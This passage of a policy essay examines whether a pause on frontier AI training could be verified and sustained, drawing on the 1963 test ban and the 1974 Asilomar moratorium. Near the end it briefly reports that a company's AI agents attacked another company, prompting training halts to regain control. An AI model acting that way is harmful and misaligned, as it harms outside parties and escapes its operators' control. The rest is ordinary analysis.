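| Identification | Weak surface waves relative to P waves | Logs, sensors close to the chips, or inspectors |
| Size | Magnitude, calibrated for the test site | Chips multiplied by time, or repeating part of the work |

A large data centre is about as easy to find as a nuclear test site. However, inspectors usually cannot tell from a distance whether it is being used for a training run, whereas seismologists can identify a nuclear test from another continent.

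### What the checks could establish in 2026

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out the most detailed plan in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. Verifiers would need to confirm that declared data centres are doing what their owners report and that nobody has hidden ones. The plan uses six layers of evidence. One is security features inside the chips. Two use outside equipment, one to tap the data passing between chips and the other to measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Ideally, each layer could expose a violation by itself.

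Some layers are closer to ready than others. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the chip and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and governments already run them in other fields. It is unclear how well these programmes would work, because that depends on how many people a secret project needs and how loyal those people are.

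Registers of chips are the nearest equivalent to the accounting of nuclear material. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Joep Meindertsma of the campaign group PauseAI, proposes a global record that follows chips from factory to buyer, with identity checks on customers and later checks on where the chips are. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that governments could compare production and sales records with the chips in declared data centres because so few companies make advanced AI chips. They could then use satellite images and electricity data as a further check. A discrepancy would show inspectors that chips are missing, but not where they are or how they are being used.

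The most striking recent progress has been in measuring power. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes an experiment in November 2026 that used a coil outside an AI chip to measure the current flowing to it. A statistical model learned what the current looked like during permitted work, which was idling and inference (running a finished model), and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of recording that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the model caught all 188 training episodes, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

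This somewhat resembles a seismic signature for training, though on a very small scale. If 100,000 chips each had a separate monitor with the same rate of false alarms, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so they would have to combine many readings before acting on any. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the recording is corrupt, the monitor can fail without any sign. Like the yield formulas of the 1980s, the method needs a calibration that both sides trust, which in practice requires on-site inspectors.

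Audited company records could show how a developer divides its computing between research, safety work and customers. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any limit short of switching off the chips would need them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) says its basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent. If that is a share of all the company's computing, the error for a company with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would equal 6,000 chips. Running at full speed, those chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's 2025 draft treaty, in about two days. Such records could therefore show that a company had moved most of its chips away from research, but not that it had kept every run below the ceiling.

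A complete halt to AI training may be easier to verify than a cap. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, distinguishes between confirming that chips only run permitted models and confirming that training stays within agreed limits, and considers the second arguably more demanding. Under a halt, any training that inspectors find at a declared site is a violation, while under a cap they must also measure it. By contrast, a 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests was much easier to monitor than a total ban, because the smallest tests are the hardest to detect.

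Inspectors inside the companies could check either kind of rule. In August 2026 AI Frontiers published a plan to let American and Chinese inspectors into each other's leading laboratories, with read-only access to messages, code and records of computing jobs. Most companies already keep such records, so the plan needs no new technology. The drawback is that each country would expose its companies' secrets to its main competitor. The plan's defence is that a state could easily steal those secrets anyway. That may be true, but it is hard for a government to say to companies it is asking to admit inspectors. In 1963 fear of spies kept the number of inspections too low for Washington to accept. The American and Soviet governments had agreed to far more intrusive visits by the late 1980s, so the political obstacle can shrink, but that took a quarter of a century.

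The field expected to build the remaining tools is small. A workshop on the subject in May 2026 drew just over 100 researchers and engineers (*AViD Workshop 2026*). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On 1 December, a self-described non-expert's survey of recent work concluded that the technical tools were not ready to deploy (David (in Somerville) 2026, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*). A treaty to pause training immediately would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. This would be simple to verify, since a data centre without power cannot train models, but it would also cut off users of existing models.

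### Runs that leave little trace

All of these checks work best on large concentrations of chips. Baker and colleagues limit their plan to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and the plan's 2023 predecessor had a similar scope. But the efficiency gains that weaken a fixed cap on computation also shrink the runs that inspectors have to find, and better distributed training lets developers combine chips at several sites. For these reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that governments may find it hard to exempt data centres with only hundreds or a few thousand chips.

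By a rough calculation, the power demand that makes a training run detectable could shrink quickly. An H100 chip draws up to about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need some 70 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to overlook. If efficiency triples each year, as MIRI assumes, about 3,700 such chips could do the same job in the same time after three years. They would need around 2.6 megawatts, no more than many factories use. Outside monitors could therefore use electricity data to identify a large site, but not to rule out small ones.

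The comparison with nuclear tests is weakest here. A one-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan would register about magnitude 4.45 today, as it would have in 1974, but instruments have improved since then, so progress has favoured the people watching for tests. In AI, sensors have to improve faster than algorithms do. The ideas behind those algorithms leave no physical trace, and Baker concedes that they, like data, are harder to track than chips. Only checks that involve people, such as interviews and whistleblowing, have much chance of detecting forbidden research.

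An agreement can be worthwhile even if some violations would go undetected. The Office of Technology Assessment considered verifiability partly a political judgement, and held that a total test ban could still serve the national interest if its benefits outweighed whatever violations might be missed. A hidden test of a fraction of a kiloton would have changed the balance between the superpowers very little. With AI, the equivalent concern is the harm that could come from a training run small enough to escape notice, and that potential harm grows each year the agreement lasts.

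Gains in algorithmic efficiency matter more the longer a pause lasts. If efficiency triples each year, the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 1.7 in six months, which a margin of safety in the limit could absorb. Over ten years, if the trend lasted that long, it would fall nearly 60,000-fold, and no register of large data centres would be enough. But a short halt agreed soon would begin before the chip registers and sensors were ready, so the parties would have to rely on inspectors, on employees willing to report a violation, and on switching off the machines they could not check.

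## The number of actors and a dispersed research community

Inspectors can check only the parties that agree to admit them, and critics of an AI pause doubt that enough would. These critics often treat two claims as one. The first is that too many companies and governments would have to agree. The second is that AI researchers, unlike the biologists of 1974, do not form a community that could hold its members to a promise. Either claim can be true without the other. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 collapsed even though it had only three parties, and a field of thousands of researchers can keep to a rule if one agency funds most of their work.

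### Who could splice genes in 1974

Few laboratories were splicing genes when the Berg letter appeared, but the number that could do so was rising quickly. Berg told Grace that once Mertz's discovery about the enzyme EcoRI had made splicing easy, researchers could buy the materials and needed no special training. Leading scientists became much more worried once less skilled colleagues could do the work. So the biologists had no bottleneck to rely on comparable to the thousands of scarce, expensive chips used in a large training run.

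The scientists in the Asilomar case belonged to a close-knit profession. Journals and the National Academy of Sciences helped to organise the moratorium, and the NIH paid for most of the research. The NIH later used its grants to enforce the safety guidelines, but nobody enforced the moratorium itself, and even scientists who disagreed with it complied. Grace concludes that scientists complied mainly because of informal social pressure.

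Academic scientists' incentives probably helped too. Biologists gained from an experiment mainly by publishing it, and publishing an experiment covered by the moratorium would have revealed the violation to all their colleagues. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a model without disclosing its training methods.

According to Grace, Berg's committee also kept the list of deferred experiments short, partly so that more scientists would accept it. The organisers of Asilomar expected disagreement and hoped to avoid a vote, but the 150 or so participants insisted on one and then overwhelmingly backed the recommendations. Pressure from colleagues may have contributed to that result. Henry Bourne, who wrote a book on the period, suggests on the basis of claims by Cohen and Boyer that some scientists were afraid to vote as they really thought.

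The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that a voluntary consensus would be harder to reach today because the field was small at the time of Asilomar and scientists now face more competition and commercial pressure.

### Who could test bombs in 1963

The three governments that negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty had carried out nearly all nuclear tests until then. France and China did not join. China denounced the treaty as an attempt by the nuclear powers to keep their monopoly, and exploded its first bomb in October 1964, fourteen months after the signing. The treaty could still serve its purpose, because each atmospheric test the three parties gave up reduced fallout regardless of what France and China did.

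The people who draft a treaty partly decide how many governments must agree to it. The 1963 test ban treaty needed only three, while the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty requires 44.

New nuclear powers also appeared slowly. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a critical article from August 2026, counts five when governments ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty and four more since. It treats this as proof that treaties do not stop weapons from spreading, and credits American protection with persuading most allies not to build them. But those four appeared over more than half a century, which gave the existing powers years to deal with each one. If the article is right about American protection, companies that are behind in AI would also need a reason to stay behind.

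### From a small pool to every firm

Supporters of the 2023 pause letter could point out that only a handful of companies had the money and chips to train a system more powerful than GPT-4. The number of top laboratories was still small in September 2026, when Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted four as the biggest: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI.

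Other developers follow some months behind, and many of them release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported in August that one such model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, had reached frontier-level performance. Someone who downloads such a model can train it further for much less than it cost to build. Many more people can therefore improve a strong model than build one from scratch, and a company can become a serious developer far faster than a state can become a nuclear power.

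| | Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Test ban, 1963 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the front | A small but growing number of laboratories | Three governments | About four companies |
| Close behind | Any competent biology laboratory | France and China | Open-weight developers, some of them Chinese |
| Wider community | About 150 people at Asilomar | Not needed for the treaty | More than 26,000 staff at three companies |
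| Hold over the whole group | Colleagues, journals and a main funder | Each government commanded its own programme | None |

Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that a moratorium would need the compliance of "every government and every firm in the computer industry". He says the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the European Union would not trust one another enough to stop, or willingly open their most advanced software and hardware to foreign inspectors. Each would have a strong incentive to break the moratorium for military or commercial advantage. Even if the others detected a breach, they could not force a large government to comply. Mueller adds that an effective pause would require surveillance and control of computing throughout the world.

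The project repeated this argument after Anthropic's June 2026 essay proposed research into verification. It had once promoted a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and had learned that the hard part was getting rival states to commit to it, rather than working out what to build.

Mueller counts too many actors for a short pause on the largest training runs. A firm that is years away from affording such a run would not have to sign anything, and a government with no firm able to afford one would have little to give up. The count becomes more realistic the longer a pause lasts, because more efficient training brings dangerous runs within reach of smaller firms. The objection about surveillance also becomes stronger as the number of firms grows.

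Nor does an agreement have to include everyone from the start. Leaders can pause without their followers for as long as their lead lasts:

months until the followers catch up = lead in months ÷ (1 − leaders' new speed as a share of the old)

With a lead of six months, the leaders could stop completely for six months or work at half speed for twelve, assuming the followers keep up their own pace. Some followers may partly depend on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Those followers would slow down if the better models stopped improving. Anthropic wants a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", according to a statement that Simon Willison quotes.

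### Why each developer continues

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the standard model of the incentive problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The numbers below are invented, and only their order matters. In each pair, the first number is the outcome's value to developer A and the second is its value to developer B.

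| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. A therefore continues in either case, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 1, when they could have had 3 if both had paused.

Verification alone doesn't change these payoffs, because a cheat loses nothing until somebody responds. Suppose inspectors detect a breach with probability *p* and the cheat then incurs a penalty *F*. Continuing while the rival pauses is now worth 4 − *pF* on average, so pausing is better whenever *pF* is greater than 1. A penalty of 4 deters cheating if inspectors catch more than a quarter of breaches. A penalty of 1.25 deters it only if they catch more than four-fifths, and a penalty below 1 fails even if they catch every breach.

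It also matters who imposes the penalty, and what each side thinks it would win by racing ahead:

| Situation | If the rival pauses | If the rival continues | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Pause 3, continue 4 | Pause 0, continue 1 | Continue |
| An authority punishes every breach, at an average cost of 2 | Pause 3, continue 2 | Pause 0, continue −1 | Pause |
| Only a rival that has paused will punish, at the same cost | Pause 3, continue 2 | Pause 0, continue 1 | Do what the rival does |
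| No penalty, but a lone lead is dangerous and worth only 2 | Pause 3, continue 2 | Pause 0, continue 1 | Do what the rival does |

A national government can act as the authority over companies in its own territory, but Mueller is right that no such authority stands above the United States and China. Only the last two situations in the table can therefore apply to them. In both, a joint pause is stable once it exists, but neither side will start unless it is confident that the other will too. If both governments believe MIRI's argument that a superintelligence would endanger its owner, they are in the last situation.

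The cheated side's simplest response is to resume its own work. Suppose the payoffs are monthly and the pause is to last six months. A party that complies throughout gets 6 × 3 = 18. If it cheats from the first day and its rival finds out after a month, it gets 4 for that month and 1 for each of the other five, or 9 in total. Cheating from the start is worthwhile only if it goes undetected for more than four months, so inspectors would not need to be especially fast. But a party that cheats in the last month gets 4 instead of 3, because the pause ends before the rival can react. Anyone who expects a rival to do this will be tempted to resume even earlier. A fixed end date therefore creates a problem that Berg's committee avoided by not setting one.

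A pause is harder to maintain when more parties are involved. If each developer has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its promise, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is 77 per cent with five developers and 36 per cent with twenty. In practice, developers watch one another, so one breach would probably lead to more, but visible compliance would also reassure the rest.

### *Pacing the Frontier*

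The best recent evidence on whether AI researchers can act together is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,134 employees of rival companies published on 28 July. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

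The signatories came from companies that compete fiercely. A launch-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) lists 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. Within a week, signatures had risen to 1,324.

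Nobody from xAI or a Chinese developer was on the launch list. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were also absent. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so his absence did not mean opposition. The Chinese technology site Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg objected in a reply published the same day, arguing that preaching AI doom and centralising control was the more dangerous course.

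The signatories were also a small minority of lab staff. Andrew Trask's count, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, puts them at 9.8 per cent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind, or about 4 per cent of 26,259 people overall. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and presumably include many people who do no research, so the share among researchers may be higher. Mowshowitz notes that far more than 4 per cent of the best-known people signed.

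This statement was a more impressive act of coordination than the 2023 pause letter because its signatories worked for the companies concerned. It still falls well short of the 1974 moratorium, since they did not promise to give anything up and nearly a quarter of them signed anonymously. They also concede the critics' point by writing that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They turned to the government because they did not think their profession could coordinate a slowdown itself.

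The statement may still be useful. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. If each developer wants to do what its rivals do, it helps for each to know that the others are worried and that they know it too. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. One obstacle specific to companies is competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, mentioned it among the difficulties.

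Four days before the statement, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies, led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed a letter defending open-weight models (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Someone can consistently support both the statement and the letter, since a pause on new training does not require withdrawing published models. But freely available models let more developers work near the frontier, which makes pacing harder to organise. The two documents look more like the work of overlapping interest groups than of one profession.

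Pressure on the companies to agree among themselves grew in September. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on all the leading laboratories to immediately set up a mutually agreed system for pacing. On 12 September Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. Berkowitz reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis publicly agreed within nine hours.

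David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, responded that if OpenAI and Anthropic meant it, they could slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, people would know they had only wanted rules that suited them. The biologists met a similar standard in 1974, but Sacks ignores a difference in stakes. A laboratory that waited seven months risked losing credit for a discovery, whereas an AI company that stops alone may lose its customers and investors.

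### Washington and Beijing

The rivalry between the United States and China is the closest parallel to the test ban negotiations of 1963. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and signed the July statement, wrote that an agreement would not have to be global at first because the two countries "seem like all you'd need to begin with". Most leading developers are in one of the two countries, and each government has power over the companies on its territory.

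Amodei wrote that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" of US companies, and that if they slow by more than that lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Berkowitz saw no comparable change of mind in China. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard argues that Amodei does not explain how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count.

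Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the American lead in months matters less than having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI takes over more research, computing power increasingly substitutes for researchers, so a country with much more of it could slow down and still recover quickly. Half of the American total would still be 4.5 times the Chinese total. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while the United States could not. If four American companies shared their country's total equally, each would have only 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project. The argument also depends on export controls continuing to keep advanced chips out of China.

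Such a gap could make the Chinese government less willing to agree, because a freeze preserves the existing order, which suits whoever is ahead. China rejected the 1963 treaty for that reason, and on one reading the Soviet Union had rejected the Baruch Plan for the same reason. In a negotiation over AI, China would be the main rival, as the Soviet Union was in 1963, but also a follower with something to gain by staying out, as China was then.

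Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026. Shortly before, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) had advised readers neither to expect a slowdown nor to rule one out. The two presidents agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They did not agree to any limits. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is".

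In June 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct communications hotline, and less than two months later they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. A modest step can therefore come shortly before a real limit, but the hotline did not necessarily lead to the treaty. By then the two governments had been negotiating about tests for nearly five years and knew exactly what divided them. American and Chinese officials have no comparable draft agreement on AI to return to.

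### Which objection applies to which precedent

The number of actors in AI is a poor reason to dismiss the biologists' moratorium as a precedent. The biologists' technique was becoming cheap and easy to use, and universal compliance did not depend on keeping it scarce. A good reason is that AI lacks a research community that can bind its members. AI developers have no main funder, and they earn their rewards from products whose methods can be kept secret. Even the most successful joint statement by their employees asked a government to act.

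The two objections reverse in importance when the precedent is the test ban instead of Asilomar. The 1963 treaty did not depend on agreement among weapon designers. Edward Teller, one of the leading American designers, testified against it, and the laboratories complied because their governments had signed it. An AI treaty could work the same way if Washington and Beijing had the legal power to stop training runs at home. The number of actors is a more serious problem, mainly because of how quickly others can join them rather than how many there are now. France and China stayed outside the 1963 treaty for decades without overtaking the countries inside it. A coalition of AI leaders might have only months before it had to bring in its closest followers or give up the pause.

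## Commercial scale and the cost of stopping

Even a pause of a few months would hurt an AI company far more than the 1974 moratorium hurt a biologist. The biologists put off some publicly funded experiments, but they kept their salaries and could do other research. A company that stops training new models risks losing revenue, investors and its place in the market. Critics conclude that the biologists' restraint is weak evidence of what companies would do, and they are largely right about a company stopping alone. But if all the leading companies stopped together, much of the loss would fall on other people, and some of the companies might gain.

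### Gene splicing before and after the money arrived

In July 1974 nobody sold anything made with recombinant DNA. The best-known young biotechnology company, Cetus in California, used older methods to improve microbes for drug makers.

Commercial interest appeared during the moratorium. Stanford filed the patent application on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, four months after both men signed the Berg letter. American law gave inventors a year from publication to apply, and the two had published in November 1973, so the university could not have patented the technique if it had waited for the Asilomar conference. The patent eventually earned about $255 million in licence fees.

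Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976, fourteen months after the conference and two months before the NIH issued its guidelines. A venture capital firm invested $100,000. Genentech first sold shares to the public in October 1980, raising about $35 million, or roughly $140 million at 2026 prices.

The NIH guidelines did not cover research that companies paid for themselves, though in 1980 the agency began to let companies register their work voluntarily. The rules still affected competition. Genentech won the race to make human insulin in bacteria, using a gene its team had assembled from chemicals, an approach the guidelines treated leniently. A rival group from Harvard wanted to copy the natural human gene, which required the highest level of containment, so in 1978 it took its experiments to a British military laboratory at Porton Down.

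The critics are right that the biologists stopped before most of them had anything to sell. But the rules the biologists wrote continued to apply as a profitable industry developed. This suggests that restraint is easier to establish before large investments than after.

But an early pause may also be less useful. In the September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that pausing "made little sense" in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available at the time. Amodei argued that by 2026 an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980: a technology is easy to control while its effects are still unclear, and by the time they are clear, control has become expensive. Supporters of the 2023 pause letter can reply that they wanted time to set up auditors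 and regulators as well as to do experiments, and that this work could have started with weaker models.

### What six months would cost in 2026

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company's annualised revenue was more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above $1 trillion, according to Martin in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview. Martin also cites a projection that spending on AI data centres and equipment could reach 2.5 per cent of US economic output in 2027, or around $800 billion. Much of the stock market depends on that spending. In autumn 2025, JPMorgan analysts estimated that 30 companies linked to AI made up about 44 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

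These sums overstate what a pause would cost, because a halt to training leaves existing models on sale. What the company loses is the income from better models, which arrives later or goes to a rival. Suppose investors value a company at $1 trillion for its future profits and expect a return of 10 per cent a year. If every one of those profits arrives six months late, the company's value becomes:

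$1,000 billion ÷ 1.10^0.5 ≈ $953 billion

The delay costs about $47 billion. If the company stops alone and permanently loses a tenth of its future profits to competitors, its value falls to about $858 billion, a loss roughly three times as large. The inputs are invented, but they show why companies care so much about whether others will stop too.

On Monday 14 September 2026, two days after the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown, the chipmaker Nvidia lost $176.6 billion in value, or 3.36 per cent, leaving it worth $5.08 trillion, according to the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经's *AI减速论”砸向芯片股* (2026). But shares in some of the biggest buyers of Nvidia's chips rose. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) recorded gains that morning of almost 2 per cent for Google's parent company, Alphabet, 1.6 per cent for Microsoft and about 1.4 per cent for Meta,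 although Amazon fell.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the large technology companies could stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they already had. Their revenue could keep rising while their spending fell. Amazon had done something similar when it cut back on new warehouses after the pandemic. On this account, the suppliers would bear much of the loss from a joint slowdown, although they would not be parties to it.

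One day's trading is weak evidence, especially when oil had climbed above $108 a barrel and investors expected interest rates to rise that week. No company had announced a halt to training, so investors were reacting only to talk. Still, the split in share prices counts against the assumption that a pause would ruin every company that had to observe it.

### Who could make the companies stop

The NIH could enforce its rules because scientists depended on its grants. The nearest equivalents in AI are the large technology companies that supply developers with computing power and own shares in them, such as Microsoft at OpenAI and Amazon and Google at Anthropic. In principle, they could refuse to supply computing power for a forbidden training run. But they profit from the developers' growth, and Google trains competing models of its own. Public shareholders would be even less suited to the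 NIH's role, because they buy shares in the hope of rapid growth.

Nuclear testing had powerful interests behind it too. Weapons laboratories depended on tests for their work and budgets, and military leaders wanted better warheads. To win support for the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, President Kennedy promised to maintain the laboratories and continue an active programme of underground tests. After the last American test, in 1992, the government gave the laboratories a new programme, worth several billion dollars a year, that used simulations and smaller experiments to check that old warheads still worked.

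The government was the weapons laboratories' only customer, so they could not carry on against its wishes. It could also afford to compensate them. AI developers sell to millions of customers and raise money from private investors, so a government that wants them to stop has to use the law. Replacing their lost income would cost far more than keeping the weapons laboratories busy did. In September 2026, an expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* said that slowing the AI race might be even harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties.

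The US government has some power to intervene. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials had also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. In one way these measures were harsher than a training pause, since they took finished products off the market, but they did not stop either company from training the next model.

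### What the companies offered in September 2026

Amodei's essay of 12 September set out three steps. First, each leading developer would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step and called on governments to require the same of other leading companies.

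*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised the evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. Altman said OpenAI would match this. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Altman also told employees the company was considering slower development, and said that safety concerns would delay its initial public offering. The heads of the other two large laboratories agreed with Amodei but offered less. Hassabis called the "direction" correct and said the details needed refining (*After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Hindustan Times, 2026).

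| Company | What its leader offered | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access for outside evaluators | None for access; limits on progress need other companies to join |
| OpenAI | The same access; a later share sale; possibly slower development | Government help needed for international coordination |
| Google DeepMind | Support for the general direction | Details to be refined |
| SpaceXAI | Musk's statement that "Dario is right" | None stated |

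None of this amounted to a pause. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Outside evaluators could help verify a later limit, which would answer one of the main objections to a voluntary agreement, but their presence alone does not slow development. The delayed share sale was the clearest commercial sacrifice, and OpenAI could reverse the delay at any time.

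Unlike the biologists and the nuclear powers, the companies also had to consider competition law. Amodei therefore asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies could start without one.

Six days after the essay, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argued that the public exchange between the companies' leaders on 12 September was an illegal agreement that would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They did not object to the companies asking for regulation or for an exemption from competition law.

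The public statements contained no timetable or speed limit, so they probably did not amount to a binding agreement. But as Felstead (2025) had warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, the threat of such cases can discourage companies from cooperating even when cooperation would benefit the public. The clearer and more effective a voluntary pause is, the more it resembles an agreement that competition law forbids. A US government waiver might not be enough, because the European Union, as Constantin notes, stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

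### President Trump's answer

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had ruled out a pause before Amodei's essay, saying China would not join one, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. On 13 September, reporters asked Trump about the companies' appeal, and he replied that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Trump allowed that "we can put guardrails" but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen.

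The next day Trump went further and called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". A week later, according to Bolt's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026), he predicted that AI would be bigger than the internet and said he would not stifle it.

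Trump's question implies that regulation would ruin the companies that asked for it. That might happen if a rule bound only American companies and Chinese rivals overtook them. Binding their main rivals too would remove much of the cost, because customers would have no better alternative.

Trump's position also leaves room for government intervention. In the same series of posts, he boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He was therefore willing to restrain companies case by case, but he rejected a general rule that would have made the limits clear to all of them.

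### Is voluntary restraint impossible?

One reading of the September statements is that commercial pressure makes voluntary restraint impossible and the companies were only talking. Luria pointed out that they had not announced a moratorium on training and said, "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down." Martin likewise thought OpenAI and Anthropic saw themselves in a prisoner's dilemma.

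Calling a pause "impossible" is too strong, however. OpenAI paused its training after its agents attacked another company in July, Axios reported, and paused it again in September. These halts seem to have been brief, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in regaining control of its systems before it continued. They show that a company with enormous commercial commitments can stop for a while when it sees an immediate danger, but not that it would pause for six months because of a danger that might arise later.

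On the second reading, the pressure is why the companies want a binding rule, which would let each of them slow down without losing customers to the others. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had asked the government for help on similar grounds. Amodei's record fits this reading fairly well. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had reported his call for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI. The lawsuit also strengthens the case for a public rule, since companies are much safer from competition claims when they obey a law than when they make a private pact.

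OpenAI's record is more mixed. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reports that Bores cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits, including one in Massachusetts. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments had not yet required, such as a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Such safeguards are useful but do not answer the charge, because a company that wants its rivals bound by a rule should be willing to accept the same constraint. A company could have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, such as preferring one federal rule to many state ones, and Altman said OpenAI would welcome a consistent federal framework.

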